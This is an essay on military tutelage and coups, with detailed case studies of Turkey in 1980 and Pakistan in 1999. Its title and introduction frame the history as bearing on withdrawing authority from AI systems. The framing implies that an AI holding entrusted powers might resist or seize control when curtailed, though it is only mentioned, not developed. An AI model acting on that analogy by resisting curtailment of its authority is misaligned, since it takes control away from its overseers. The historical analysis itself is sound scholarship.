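# When armies with reserved powers stage coups, and what that implies for withdrawing authority from AI systems

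## What military tutelage is, and when it is said to end in a coup

Military tutelage is an arrangement in which civilians hold office through competitive elections, but the armed forces keep the power to overrule or limit them. A cabinet may run the schools and the tax office, yet be unable to dismiss the head of the army, see the whole defence budget or amend the constitution without the officers' consent. Turkey, Pakistan, Thailand and Myanmar have all had some version of this arrangement, and in each the armed forces at some point seized power outright, even though they already held much of it.

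Officers who can already block whatever they dislike seem to have little need for a coup, which is dangerous for the people who stage it. When they have staged one anyway, a common explanation is that civilians had begun to take that power away. If so, this may matter to anyone who plans to withdraw authority from a body that already exercises it, including an AI system, but how far it applies to other cases depends on why the officers acted.

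### Tutelary powers, reserved domains and vetoes

Much of the vocabulary of military tutelage comes from studies of countries that left authoritarian rule in the 1970s and 1980s. *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (Valenzuela, 1990) describes ways a democracy can remain incomplete after a free election has produced a civilian government. One is tutelary power, which is broad oversight of the government and its policies, without clear limits. Another is the reserved domain, a specific policy area, such as military budgets or promotions, that elected officials do not control in practice.

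Chile's armed forces had both tutelary powers and a reserved domain when General Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in March 1990. The constitution he had enacted in 1980 made them guarantors of the institutional order but did not specify how they should carry out that role. Military and police commanders held four of the eight seats on a National Security Council that could demand information from any official. Pinochet had the right to stay on as army commander for eight years, and he refused to resign when Patricio Aylwin, the incoming president, asked him to. The reserved domain was narrower and more exact than these tutelary powers. The armed forces drew a large part of their income automatically from copper sales, with a floor at the 1989 level in real terms, and ministers had almost no say over promotions, arms purchases or what the military academies taught.

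Many democracies put some policy out of the reach of elected politicians, and Valenzuela gives the US Federal Reserve as an example. A reserved domain differs because officers impose it and maintain it through "veiled or explicit menaces of a return to authoritarian rule", whereas elected politicians agree to insulate a central bank. Some armies are much better able to impose one than others. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, argue that a military with a firm hierarchy can bargain for the most generous terms as it leaves office if only a weak coalition is pushing it out.

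A veto is the power to block a decision, either by law or by a credible threat. Myanmar's 2008 constitution gave the army a legal veto over major amendments by reserving a quarter of the seats in parliament for soldiers and requiring more than three-quarters of the votes to pass such amendments. An army with no seats can also hold a veto if ministers drop any bill that a general publicly opposes.

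Blocking is only one of the roles an army can play. Political scientists who classify tutelary regimes also describe armies that rule directly in some fields, usually defence and internal security, and armies that act as partners whose cooperation the cabinet needs to govern. The same army can play all three roles at once, in different fields. These scholars treat military interference as a separate dimension from the competitiveness of elections and the state of civil liberties, because the army can still constrain a government that came to power in a genuine election.

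### Where tutelage stops and a coup begins

A coup is an illegal seizure of executive power by the armed forces or another part of the state. Argentina in 1976 is a clear example because the armed forces overthrew the government and ran the country themselves. A scale helps classify interventions that are harder to label.

Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962) treated the military as an independent political force, according to *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (2014), and studied officers' disposition to intervene, their opportunities to do so and how far they could go. Finer named four levels of intervention. At the first, influence, officers try to persuade ministers, much as any department of state would. At the second, blackmail, they threaten the government, for instance with leaving it undefended or attacking it, unless it meets their demands. At the third, displacement, they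 replace one civilian government with another. At the fourth, supplantment, they end civilian rule and govern in its place.

Tutelage sits on the lower half of this scale, mostly at blackmail, even where a constitution has made the threat a formal procedure. A coup belongs to the upper half. The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a cabinet that resigns after an ultimatum has lost office to the army although no soldier has occupied a ministry. Still, the scale narrows the puzzle to why officers who have been getting their way through pressure give up on it.

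It also helps to distinguish an army's powers from how openly it fights the government. Alfred Stepan's *Rethinking Military Politics*, a 1988 study of Brazil and its southern neighbours, measured separately the military's prerogatives, the powers and privileges that officers treat as theirs by right, and its contestation, how hard they fight the government. As Pion-Berlin summarises it in *The Armed Forces and Politics*, civilian control is weakest where the armed forces struggle for a wider political role and win, and strongest where they accept limited prerogatives. An army with large prerogatives and nothing to contest will look quiet. Similarly, Valenzuela observed that elected leaders may succeed one another for a long time simply because each is careful not to challenge the military. A calm decade is therefore poor evidence that civilians are in charge. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues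 named the habit of treating it as good evidence in the title of *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*.

### The claim, and what would count as a curtailment

Armies with vetoes are said to seize power because civilians move to curtail them. The historian Richard Kohn makes this claim cautiously in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, writing that civilians in new democracies who try to gain supremacy over military affairs risk defiance and, if they lack public support, perhaps intervention. Eric Nordlinger had gone further in 1977, arguing that the military's most common motive for intervening, by far, was to defend or enlarge its own institutional interests.

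Valenzuela's account of what sustains tutelage may explain why. He argued that tutelary powers and reserved domains could not last without the threat of overthrow. As long as politicians believe the threat, they accommodate it, and each success encourages officers to use it again. Parties that share the army's preferences learn to use it too, since the possibility of intervention wins them concessions they could not get by bargaining. If a government takes one of these powers away and the army does nothing, the threat becomes less believable and the next step becomes easier for the government. Officers who expect more such steps may prefer to act while they still can, particularly if no promise to stop would bind a stronger government later (theorists call this a commitment problem).

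The claim is meaningful only if "curtail" is defined narrowly, because almost every government does something that its officers resent. Pion-Berlin, reviewing more than a decade of civilian rule in Latin America, listed military complaints about human rights trials, falling salaries, poor equipment and the lack of new missions, yet democracy had slowly gained ground there. So a low pay rise does not count as a curtailment here. The term means a civilian step that reduces a reserved domain, a veto or the means of defending either, such as taking away the generals' power to choose who becomes a general.

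Pion-Berlin distinguishes defensive military autonomy, in which officers want to run their own profession without political meddling, from offensive autonomy, in which they seek control over decisions that belong to the government. He thought that Latin American armies had moved towards the defensive sort by the early 1990s. An army of this kind might have no wish to govern but might still react badly to a politician who reshuffles its command, which is one reason to look closely at what civilians were taking away.

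### Rival explanations

Coup leaders tend to cite public disorder, and this explanation has serious academic support. Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that military intervention is caused mainly by a country's political institutions, not its army. In his account, officers typically step in when social conflict is escalating and the government has lost its authority. In Argentina, guerrilla violence, labour unrest and student militancy rose steeply before the coup of 1976, but the officers who had taken power in 1966 did so in comparative calm, as Pion-Berlin points out. Disorder is evidently not necessary for a coup, but it may well make one easier by reducing the number of people who would resist, which would help officers with almost any motive.

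Personal ambition is difficult to establish as the motive for a coup, since a general who plots for himself has every reason to talk about the nation. The outcome does not settle the motive either. Chile's regime of 1973 began as rule by the armed forces as an institution and soon became Pinochet's personal dictatorship, but that is much better evidence of how he used power than of why the commanders seized it.

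Pion-Berlin thinks scholars were wrong when they dismissed ideology as a cover for interests, and he proposes ways to tell conviction from an excuse. If officers are acting on conviction, the ideas should have spread through the ranks and the war colleges years before the coup, officers should not drop them as soon as they stop being useful, and changes in doctrine should come before changes in behaviour. Even with these tests, it is easy to credit the wrong ideas. The conventional account of Peru's 1968 military government traced its reforms to the doctrine of a military college, the Centro de Altos Estudios Militares. Daniel Masterson, whose history of the Peruvian military Pion-Berlin reviews, found that the college had negligible influence on the plot. Nearly everyone closely involved had spent formative years in army intelligence, which by his account was a centre of radical thinking.

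Pressure from junior officers can also lead to a coup. Augusto Leguía, who ruled Peru from 1919 to 1930, built up a loyal following in the army through selective and often unscheduled promotions and transfers. Morale suffered, and restive junior officers eventually joined Lieutenant Colonel Luis Sánchez Cerro in overthrowing Leguía. This coup could equally be classed as a response to curtailment, because the officers were angry that a politician was interfering in promotions. Several explanations will often be true of the same coup, and it is then useful to ask which of these causes it could have happened without.

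### Four questions for every case

1. **Was a domain, or the means of defending it, being reduced?** This calls for a specific act, such as a bill, a dismissal, a prosecution or a budget, and some idea of how far it had got. The means of defence deserve as much attention as the powers themselves. An army can keep every legal privilege and still lose the commanders who would have fought for them.
2. **Did this come before the decision to seize power?** The date that matters is the date of the decision, which may be months earlier than the tanks. The trigger, the event after which officers moved, is usually the best documented part of any coup, and it may have done no more than fix the day.
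3. **Is there evidence that it moved the officers?** Orders, minutes and private letters from before the coup are worth more than speeches from after it. Pion-Berlin's tests for ideology carry over well, because a grievance that officers were already airing a year earlier is harder to dismiss as an afterthought.
4. **Were milder steps tried, or closed off?** If blackmail was still working, a threatened reserved domain does not explain why officers went further. If ministers had started to ignore warnings, or had removed the people who delivered them, it explains a good deal more.

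Answering yes to the first two questions establishes only the order of events. The claim also requires a yes to the third, and the answer to the fourth distinguishes a defensive coup from one that officers wanted anyway.

### Why four coups cannot prove it

Turkey in 1980, Pakistan in 1999, Thailand in 2014 and Myanmar in 2021 are natural cases to study, but they are flawed evidence because they were selected for having had a coup. Suppose that under tutelage civilians make some move against the army's powers in nine years out of ten. Nine coups in ten would then fall in a year with such a move even if the moves had no effect. We cannot tell whether such moves lead to coups without also looking at the years in which civilians made them and no coup followed.

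In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes showed that the danger is practical. She took three well-known and highly regarded studies in comparative politics that were built on cases where the outcome of interest had occurred, and tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed all three times.

Cases without a coup are easy to find. François Duvalier of Haiti did nearly everything to his army that is supposed to provoke one. He dismissed officers he feared, promoted loyal and badly trained men over the rest, closed the military academy and raised a rival force, the Tonton Macoutes. He and his son ruled for twenty-nine years. Looking only at coups would miss that a ruler can strip an army of its powers and survive, apparently because the same measures strip it of the ability to conspire. But Duvalier was a dictator, and his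 case may be a poor guide to what happens to an elected cabinet. *Insights and Pitfalls* identifies disagreement over the right comparison as a recurring part of debates about selection bias, since people have to agree on the comparison before they can say that a sample is skewed. For this claim, the right comparison is countries where elected civilians governed alongside an army that could plausibly have removed them.

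Within that group, the claim would be weakened if an army's powers were reduced without a coup (possibly Chile between 1990 and 1993) or if an army staged a coup when nobody was reducing its powers (possibly Egypt in 2013).

Adding them still leaves a bias, because politicians can also anticipate a coup. The cautious governments that Valenzuela described never try to curtail their army's powers, so the curtailments on record come disproportionately from governments that thought they could avoid a coup. Some of them were right. The share of recorded curtailments that ended in coups therefore probably understates how dangerous the same step would have been for the governments that never tried.

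## Turkey 1980: a coup after ignored warnings

On 12 September 1980 Turkey's armed forces removed an elected government for the third time in just over twenty years. Their commanders had been warning politicians since the previous December, and they already had a constitutional body for expressing their views. Süleyman Demirel, the prime minister they overthrew, had granted many of their requests. The coup is therefore difficult to reconcile with the claim that armies with reserved powers seize control to stop civilians from curtailing them.

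### The army's place in politics before 1980

The army owed its formal political role to its first coup, in 1960. The constitution of 1961 created the National Security Council, which brought the top commanders together with the president and ministers to discuss politics and security. *Role of the Military in Turkish Politics* (Terzić, 2011) says the officers also set a precedent that the presidency should go to a senior military man. Parliament hardly examined the defence budget, and members used the annual debate on it to display their patriotism.

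In 1971 the commanders on the Council brought down a government without taking its place. On 12 March they sent Demirel, who was prime minister then too, a memorandum demanding that he govern more decisively or step down, and he resigned. His party kept its majority in parliament, but non-party cabinets ran the country alongside the Council until the elections of 1973, which counts as displacement on Finer's scale. Constitutional amendments from the same period changed the Council's statements to the cabinet from "views" to the stronger "recommendations".

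From December 1978 the army was also administering martial law in a growing number of provinces, as left-wing and right-wing militants fought in the streets. It therefore had many ways to put pressure on a government, and in 1971 a single memorandum from the military had been enough to make one resign.

### The letter of 27 December 1979

Planning for the coup began while Bülent Ecevit, leader of the centre-left Republican People's Party, was still prime minister. In the second half of 1979, on Terzić's account, senior officers stopped asking whether to intervene and began discussing when and how. General Kenan Evren, the chief of the general staff, confined planning to a small group in which his deputy, General Haydar Saltık, handled the details. Ecevit resigned in October after losing by-elections. Demirel, of the centre-right Justice Party, formed a minority government in November with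 outside support from an Islamist party and a far-right one.

Evren consulted his senior commanders in Istanbul on 13 December. Uçar's (2026) study of relations between the army and this last government, *12 Eylül 1980 Askerî Darbesi Öncesinin Son Demokratik Hükûmeti Dönemi Ordu-Hükûmet İlişkileri*, reconstructs the meeting largely from Evren's memoirs. General Bedrettin Demirel, who shared the prime minister's surname, wanted to intervene at once because people were dying every day. Most of the others thought conditions were not yet right. They also rejected a repeat of 1971 because they thought supervising a non-party cabinet had failed. They agreed to Evren's proposal to send a warning letter. The journalist Mehmet Ali Birand, quoted by Terzić, described the mood as "give the politicians enough rope to hang themselves".

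The commanders signed the letter on 27 December and gave it to President Fahri Korutürk. They addressed it to all the parties and constitutional bodies, urging them to unite against terrorism and stop obstructing security laws. Unlike the memorandum of 1971, it contained no ultimatum. Evren told his fellow signatories he expected it to change nothing, but that they should do their duty so that history would not reproach them. When Korutürk asked a few days later what they would do if the politicians ignored it, Evren said that as a last resort they would intervene and close parliament.

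Korutürk gave copies to both party leaders on 2 January 1980, and each concluded the letter was meant for someone else. Demirel said that his government was only about a month old and could not have caused the crisis. Ecevit said that he had been asking for talks between the two big parties and that Demirel had not responded. People in Ankara joked that Evren must have written to the people, because he was dissatisfied with their conduct.

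Two days later Demirel complained to Evren in person that the army had gone over the government's head. He said that the constitution made the chief of staff answerable to the prime minister, and that he himself had done everything the army asked since taking office. Evren replied that the letter was not aimed at the government. He said this partly because he feared that Demirel would resign and that people would accuse the army of creating a crisis to exploit it. Demirel kept refusing Ecevit's offers of a coalition, arguing that one formed now would look like the result of military pressure.

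The politicians partly heeded the warning letter, which had some effect on the cabinet but only a brief one on parliament. On 7 January Demirel spent three and a half hours with the commanders, who brought a six-page list of measures against terrorism, including wider powers for martial-law commanders, detention for thirty days instead of fifteen, and controls on what people could say on state radio and television. Demirel told them that he could not do all of it under a democratic system, but he asked them to pick out the urgent items and put those to the Council. The CIA's *The Generals Take Command in Turkey* (1980), a memorandum written in the fortnight after the coup, credits the army's warnings with emboldening Demirel to pass sweeping economic reforms and to propose security laws that the military had recommended. The warnings also quietened the opposition for a while.

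### From the letter to 12 September

Korutürk's term ended in the spring, and parliament could not agree on a successor. By Uçar's count, its members voted 115 times without electing anyone. The commanders considered sending a second letter but decided it would be useless. On 24 April Evren noted that they would wait one more week, and that if the parties carried on as before, there would be no alternative to intervention. By his account, senior commanders decided to intervene at a meeting on 24 May.

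The commanders' own subordinates gave them another reason to act. A staff report of March 1980 advised Evren to carry out the coup without further delay, because lower-ranking officers might otherwise act on their own. This had happened in 1960. *Military intervention, institutional restructuring, and ideological politics, 1960–1971* notes that the 1960 coup was the only successful one to come from outside the chain of command. The officers who carried it out later retired about 90% of the generals and 40% of the colonels and majors. Other officers attempted coups in 1962 and 1963. Esen (2020) describes an officer corps split into rival ideological factions throughout the Cold War.

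By 1979 the conflict between militants was spreading into the army. Mehmet Ali Ağca, a right-wing gunman under sentence of death for killing a newspaper editor, escaped from a military prison, and the authorities charged forty-one of its personnel with helping him. Birand thought the December letter was partly meant to reassure the ranks that the commanders were in control and to deter anyone in the army planning to act on their own. Still, the commanders let almost six months pass between the March report and the coup, and they abandoned one date because of how it would look. They probably did fear a coup from below, but the fear does not seem to have been urgent enough to determine when they acted.

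The plan, called Operation Flag, was ready by about May. On 17 June the high command set it for 11 July. Ecevit was then trying to bring down Demirel's government with the help of the Islamist National Salvation Party, but the party backed out and Demirel survived a confidence vote on 2 July. Evren postponed the operation because a coup just after the vote might look like an attempt to remove Demirel on Ecevit's behalf. Terzić gives two further reasons for the delay: negotiations over Turkey's foreign debt were due on 22 July, and it seemed better to wait until the army had completed its annual promotions and retirements in August.

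The sources disagree about when the commanders chose the final date. Terzić, who mostly follows Birand, gives 9 August. Uçar, who follows Evren's memoirs, gives 26 August and adds that the commanders first settled on 5 September, then postponed by a week because two officers in key posts were too new to be ready. Evren liked the 7th or the 17th, because the number seven had played a part in his life, but neither fell on a Friday. A Friday coup would give the army a weekend when banks and offices were closed anyway. A NATO exercise would also explain the unusual troop movements.

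On 5 September the Republicans and the National Salvation Party voted the foreign minister out of office. The next day the National Salvation Party held a rally in Konya, where demonstrators called for Islamic law and obstructed the national anthem. *Military Interlude*, in the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, describes these acts as a direct challenge to the military and to Kemalism, the secular nationalist doctrine of the republic's founder, Kemal Atatürk. It says Evren met the commanders in secret on 7 September to set plans for a coup in motion. On either dating of the August decision, however, the commanders had already chosen 12 September, so the rally cannot have caused the coup. It may have strengthened their resolve and given them a justification to cite afterwards.

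Before dawn on 12 September troops occupied the broadcasting stations and detained the party leaders. Nobody offered organised resistance.

### Was anyone taking power away from the army?

A few events might count as curtailments of the military's power. In 1973 parliament rebuffed the military by declining to elect General Faruk Gürler as president, an office the military had come to regard as its own. Demirel later said that his party had backed Korutürk, who was elected instead, because he promised not to act on the soldiers' word. But the army accepted the result for seven years, and Korutürk was a retired admiral.

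A 1977 dispute over who should command the land forces is a more relevant kind of dispute, since control of senior appointments is one of the powers an army has most reason to defend. It does not appear to have done lasting damage. Uçar notes that in 1978 the Supreme Military Council, which decides promotions, reshaped the high command into a group that could work well together. He mentions neither the Gürler affair nor the 1977 dispute in his account of the commanders' deliberations before the coup.

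In 1978, nearer the start of the planning, Ecevit came closer to the army's reserved domain. He proposed a new national security concept that drew on Yugoslavia's model of rapid civilian mobilisation. He also pressed the high command to deal with the Counter-Guerrilla, a secret organisation for which the military had armed civilians against a possible communist infiltration. Many officers concluded that he was trying to discredit them. But if this had been the main reason for planning a coup, the planning should have lost momentum when Ecevit fell in October 1979. It continued under Demirel, whom the officers had much less reason to fear. Evren later said that the letter went to Demirel instead of Ecevit only because of the timing of the by-elections.

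The remaining dispute, over martial-law powers, did come shortly before the coup. On 22 June 1980 General Necdet Üruğ, who commanded the First Army and martial law in Istanbul, told Demirel that his forces had reached the limit of their strength. Demirel answered that the army had received the powers it asked for and should use them. In July Evren complained to the Council that Italy had beaten terrorism by giving a general every kind of authority, while Turkey had not. But refusing to enlarge a power is different from reducing it, and Evren himself said his complaint was with the legislature, since he knew the government wanted the new laws. The political scientist Ümit Cizre, whom Uçar cites, considers the quarrel a symptom of a relationship that had already broken down.

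Demirel took care not to threaten the commanders. He later admitted that he had considered retiring them when the letter arrived. But removing the chief of staff required the president's signature, and Demirel was unsure of President Korutürk's support. He also distrusted Ecevit and thought that the whole chain of command was behind the letter, so he delayed. His government extended the terms of the land forces and air force commanders, and would have extended the navy commander's if it had found a legal basis. When his foreign minister reported talk in Brussels of a coup, Demirel told him not to worry, because the government was passing the laws the army wanted and it was the other side that blocked them.

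The 1980 coup fits the claim poorly, because the army was losing neither a reserved domain nor a veto, and civilians were not dismantling its means of defending them. The 1960 coup fits much better. Prime Minister Adnan Menderes thought the military took too large a share of national income, and he purged officers he suspected of sympathizing with the opposition.

### Disorder, deadlock and the army's own interests

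The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1980) gave a simpler explanation on the day of the coup, 12 September, reporting that the military had acted "out of exasperation with the growing anarchy and political stagnation in the country". Its analysts linked the timing more to security and the lack of a president than to the economy, which was starting to recover. They counted more than 600 deaths in July and August, or about ten a day, including prominent politicians, trade union leaders, soldiers and policemen. The longer memorandum puts the summer's toll higher, at 15 a day, but either figure suggests a country close to civil war.

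The CIA was less reliable on the immediate cause. Its first report named the opposition's attempt to bring down the government as the trigger, and the next day's *National Intelligence Daily* repeated press reports that the trigger was booby-trapped communist posters in Ankara. Both events came after the commanders had set the date for the coup. The analysts were writing within hours of the coup, without the records and memoirs that later showed how long the planning had taken. Their broader reading is better supported because it agrees with what the commanders wrote beforehand. The December letter and the January list both dealt with public order, and neither complained that civilians were interfering in matters reserved for the army.

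Tanel Demirel (2003), in *The Turkish Military's Decision To Intervene*, also argues that terrorism was the key element driving the soldiers. He adds that they turned to a coup so easily because they believed they were the true guardians of the state, which made intervention seem legitimate to them, and civilians encouraged that belief. The combination of terrorism and this belief may explain why Turkey had a coup when other countries have suffered terrorism without one.

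Some accounts stress the army's own interests. *The Cambridge History of Turkey* argues that the army's tutelary powers depended on steering civilian policy away from anything that would challenge its special place in politics and society. The dissertation *12 Eylül Türk siyasetinde sivil-asker ilişkileri(1980-1987)* holds that groups within the army exploited public distrust of politicians to remake society on a military model. *A Historical Perspective on the July 2016 Coup Attempt in Turkey* also cites the military's desire to promote its commercial interests, which it considers a regular driver of Turkish interventions.

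The argument that commercial interests drove the 1980 coup is weak. Officers earned somewhat more than civil servants but considerably less than people in private business, and Terzić finds relatively few cases of officers using their rank to extract money from companies, unlike in Egypt and Algeria. Officers did have professional grievances, since an American arms embargo after the 1974 Cyprus intervention had left them with obsolete equipment, but a coup could not be expected to solve a problem caused by American policy.

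There is more evidence for the idea that the officers wanted to remake society. Some planners argued openly for building a new Turkey that could withstand its politicians, because half-measures had failed in 1960 and 1971. But the fifteen-page plan they finished in May contained almost nothing about how to govern afterwards, beyond amending the constitution, purging party militants from the civil service and returning to Atatürk's principles. Officers acting mainly to enlarge their own powers would surely have worked out which powers they wanted.

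The commanders' delay is the best evidence that public safety was not their only concern. In December 1979 one of their own generals argued to them that people would die if they waited. Most of them chose to wait anyway, because they wanted the public and foreign governments to see a coup as the last resort. Disorder gave them a reason to intervene and also made intervention acceptable. In *Political Instability in Turkey During the 1970s*, Gunter mentions a young mother in an Ankara slum who remembered 12 September as the first night without shooting in the streets.

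Terrorist incidents fell by more than 90% after the coup, and sceptics have asked why the army could restore order so quickly if it had lacked the means before. The speed of the change gives some weight to Demirel's complaint that the commanders were not using the powers they had. But the army also arrested about 122,600 people in the first year, and there were numerous reports that interrogators tortured suspects, which no elected government had authorised. So the sudden calm does not show that the commanders had held back on purpose.

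In 1980 the commanders had no way to make parliament act. A veto can stop a bill or a candidate, but it cannot produce a majority for a president or make two rivals govern together. Demirel seldom refused the commanders anything, so pressing him harder would have gained them little. Tutelage can therefore also end in a coup when officers give up on pressure because it cannot deliver what they want, even though nobody is trying to take away their power to apply it.

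### The 1982 constitution

The commanders ruled for a little over three years. Before leaving, they wrote a post-coup settlement, meaning the constitution and laws under which civilians would return to office. A five-member military council, which had taken the National Security Council's name, appointed all 160 members of the assembly that drafted the constitution and kept the final say for itself. Turks voted on the text on 7 November 1982, with 91.4% of votes in favour. A yes vote also made Evren president for seven years. Nobody could stand against him, and the council had banned criticism of his speeches in support of the constitution.

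The council also dissolved the old parties and barred their leading figures, whom the commanders blamed for the crisis, from politics for up to ten years. It approved only three of the fifteen new parties that applied to contest the November 1983 election. A party now needed 10% of the national vote to enter parliament, a rule meant to stop small parties from forcing concessions from large ones as they had in the 1970s. Voters still put the generals' preferred party last, with about 23%, and gave a parliamentary majority to Turgut Özal's Motherland Party, which they considered the most distant from the military.

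However, the army's influence no longer depended on who won elections. The president gained the right to appoint every judge of the Constitutional Court and to call an early election if a government lost a confidence vote. The National Security Council returned with the same balance of officers and civilians as under the 1961 constitution. It had previously offered the cabinet its views, but in 1982 the commanders required ministers to give its decisions "priority consideration". Ecevit called the result "an army regime in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes. The army's supervision of civilian governments eventually declined, although the general staff was still confident enough to issue a public memorandum in 2007.

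## Pakistan 1999: a coup within hours of the army chief's dismissal

The Pakistani coup of 12 October 1999 had a much clearer trigger than the Turkish one. At about 5 p.m., state television announced that the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had retired the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka. Within a few hours, soldiers had taken the television station and confined Sharif to his house. The elected government was plainly interfering in something the army regarded as its own. Why the generals needed a coup to stop it is less obvious, since they had helped remove several governments without one over the previous decade.

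### Removing governments by presidential order

The usual instrument was Article 58(2)(b) of the constitution, which allowed the president to dissolve the National Assembly, the lower house, at his own discretion if he judged that the situation required it. Dissolution also removed the cabinet, and elections had to follow within ninety days. General Zia ul-Haq, who had seized power in 1977, made parliament accept the article in the *Constitution (Eighth Amendment) Act, 1985* as one of his conditions for lifting martial law. The amendment also let the president appoint the heads of the armed services.

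Shah (2014), in *The Army and Democracy*, which draws on interviews with Pakistani officers, calls these constitutional coup powers. One retired lieutenant general told him that if civilians misgoverned, "the president could reset the system".

Zia, who was both president and army chief, was the first to use the article. In May 1988 he dissolved the assembly and dismissed Mohammad Khan Junejo, a prime minister he had picked. Junejo had criticised the generals' perks and ordered an inquiry into an explosion at an army ammunition depot. After Zia died in a plane crash, the Supreme Court declared the dissolution unconstitutional but did not restore the assembly. Zia's successor as army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, claimed in 1993 that he had advised the court against restoring it, according to The News' *Constitutional amendments*.

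After Zia, the president was a civilian, so the army needed one who would cooperate. Benazir Bhutto's Pakistan People's Party won the most seats in the November 1988 election, but the generals kept her from taking office until she agreed to their terms. They are believed to have demanded that she keep their candidate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, as president, continue existing policy on India and Afghanistan, and leave the army's budget and internal affairs alone.

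Bhutto soon tested the last of these. She put a retired general in charge of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the main military intelligence agency, and tried to retire the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. She also tried to extend a corps commander's service, apparently so that he could replace Beg. In August 1990 the corps commanders, the generals who lead the army's main formations, decided to remove her, and Ishaq Khan dismissed her days later. Troops took over government buildings. Bhutto said the army's legal branch had drafted the dismissal order.

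The commanders then chose Sharif as prime minister. ISI had helped build and finance the alliance he led, so he began as the head of an allied party that the armed forces trusted to protect their interests through elections and parliament. That trust did not last, and in April 1993, after Sharif had asked a parliamentary subcommittee to review Article 58(2)(b), Ishaq Khan dismissed him with the consent of a new army chief, General Waheed Kakar. The Supreme Court reinstated Sharif in May, but he and the president kept fighting, and Kakar pressed both to resign. Bhutto returned to office that year and lost it in November 1996, when President Farooq Leghari dissolved the assembly. The army had warned Leghari of unrest in its ranks and given him evidence of corruption involving her husband.

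The presidents justified these dismissals mainly by alleging corruption and mismanagement. Shah argues in *The Transition to 'Guided' Democracy in Pakistan* that corruption hardly ever triggered them, and that governments fell after they exceeded limits the military had set. This fits the 1990 dismissal very well but the 1996 one less well, because in her second term Bhutto had been careful about security policy and had backed the army's support for the Taliban in Afghanistan.

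### Did the Thirteenth Amendment leave only a coup?

Sharif returned to power in February 1997 with a two-thirds majority. In April, with the support of Bhutto's party, parliament passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished the president's power to dissolve the assembly on his own initiative and gave the prime minister back control over appointing service chiefs. Sharif's government also abolished the Council for Defence and National Security, which Leghari had created at the army's request a month before the election.

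The next time the army removed a government, it used force, and the amendment may have left it no other way. Sharif was harder to remove than his predecessors. His two-thirds majority would have made a vote of no confidence hopeless. The army had backed one against Bhutto in 1989, and it failed even though she had only a fragile coalition.

However, the army passed up a chance to recover the dissolution power within months of losing it. Late in 1997 Sharif quarrelled with the chief justice over judicial appointments, and the chief justice annulled the Thirteenth Amendment so that President Leghari could dismiss Sharif. Other judges rebelled and reversed the decision. The army, then under General Jehangir Karamat, could have backed Leghari. It withdrew its support from him instead, because it thought this wiser than removing a government with so large a majority, and he resigned.

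The power had also never belonged to the army, so abolishing the article weakened the president and not the army chief, as JURIST's *Pakistan's Proposed Constitutional Amendment* (2008) points out. By 1999 the president was Rafiq Tarar, a protégé of the Sharif family, who would have been very unlikely to use the power against them. The army had already shown that it could manage without the article. Jaffrelot's *Going Back to Rawalpindi* (2014) cites the two resignations of 1993 as evidence that the army does not have to seize power to be the country's strongest institution.

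So the abolition made it harder to remove a prime minister quietly, but a coup was still not the only option. The amendment's clause on appointments probably mattered more. Ishaq Khan had blocked Bhutto's attempt to retire the chairman of the joint chiefs, and in 1993 he ignored Sharif's preference for army chief. After April 1997 the president could no longer protect the high command from the prime minister in this way.

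### Karamat goes quietly

Sharif used his new freedom in October 1998 to force Karamat out. In a speech at the Naval War College in Lahore on 5 October, Karamat criticised the government's "insecurity-driven expedient policies" and proposed a National Security Council that would give the military a formal role in government. Zia had wanted such a council in 1985, but parliament had refused to ratify it. According to Abbas in *How did Musharraf depose Nawaz Sharif?*, Sharif took the speech as grounds for removing Karamat. He told Karamat, who was three months from retirement, to leave within forty-eight hours, and Karamat complied.

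Forcing out the army's chief for requesting a council weakened the army's control over its own command, though refusing the council took away no power the army already held. Many officers were furious. A former corps commander told Shah that the army "is not just any other department of the government". The high command tacitly agreed not to accept the removal of another chief. Some may have wanted to go further. Dawn's *Book verifies Sharif’s version of coup* reports that, in his memoir, Musharraf says Lieutenant General Ali Kuli Khan had suggested a coup at a commanders' meeting and Karamat rejected it. Musharraf had been Khan's rival for the top post, so his account should be treated with some caution.

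Sharif passed over Khan and another senior general to appoint Musharraf. Musharraf's family were Muhajirs, Urdu-speaking migrants from India, and Sharif reportedly assumed that Musharraf had no following in the army to turn against the government. Musharraf quickly put men he trusted in command of the corps at Rawalpindi, Lahore, Karachi and Multan. Sharif made Lieutenant General Khawaja Ziauddin head of ISI without consulting Musharraf.

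### Kargil and the dispute over blame

The two men soon clashed over India policy, which the army had long reserved for itself. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 in response to Indian tests, and the resulting sanctions hurt an already weak economy, which gave Sharif a strong reason to seek peace. One of his close aides told Shah that Sharif also hoped normal relations with India would reduce the military's power at home. In February 1999 Sharif received the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, in Lahore, and they agreed to settle their countries' disputes peacefully, including the one over Kashmir.

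Musharraf and three other generals were meanwhile carrying out a secret operation in Kashmir. From December 1998 they sent troops across the Line of Control, which divides the territory, to occupy heights in the Kargil sector on the Indian side. They expected that India would not escalate, and that fear of a war between nuclear powers would bring in foreign mediators while Pakistan still held the ground. But India counter-attacked, and foreign governments pressed Pakistan to withdraw. On 4 July 1999 Sharif flew to Washington and agreed with President Clinton to pull the troops back.

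Whether Sharif had approved the operation is still in dispute. Musharraf says the army briefed Sharif on 29 January and 5 February. Sharif denies any prior knowledge, and his foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, says a briefing in March mentioned only increased activity by militants. Shah finds the civilian version more convincing, mainly because of a call on 26 May that Indian intelligence reportedly intercepted. On the call, Lieutenant General Mohammad Aziz Khan, the chief of general staff, told Musharraf that Sharif claimed to have found out seven days earlier, at the same time as the corps commanders.

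After the withdrawal, Sharif said that the army had kept information from him. Musharraf toured the garrisons in August, where he faced hard questions from his officers and blamed Sharif for the withdrawal, although he had reportedly asked Sharif to find a way out. Admiral Fasih Bokhari, the head of the navy, later said that Sharif was considering prosecuting Musharraf and the others responsible, and that this was the motive for the coup. Shah thinks it is unclear whether Sharif would have prosecuted them, though he had decided to dismiss Musharraf at a good moment.

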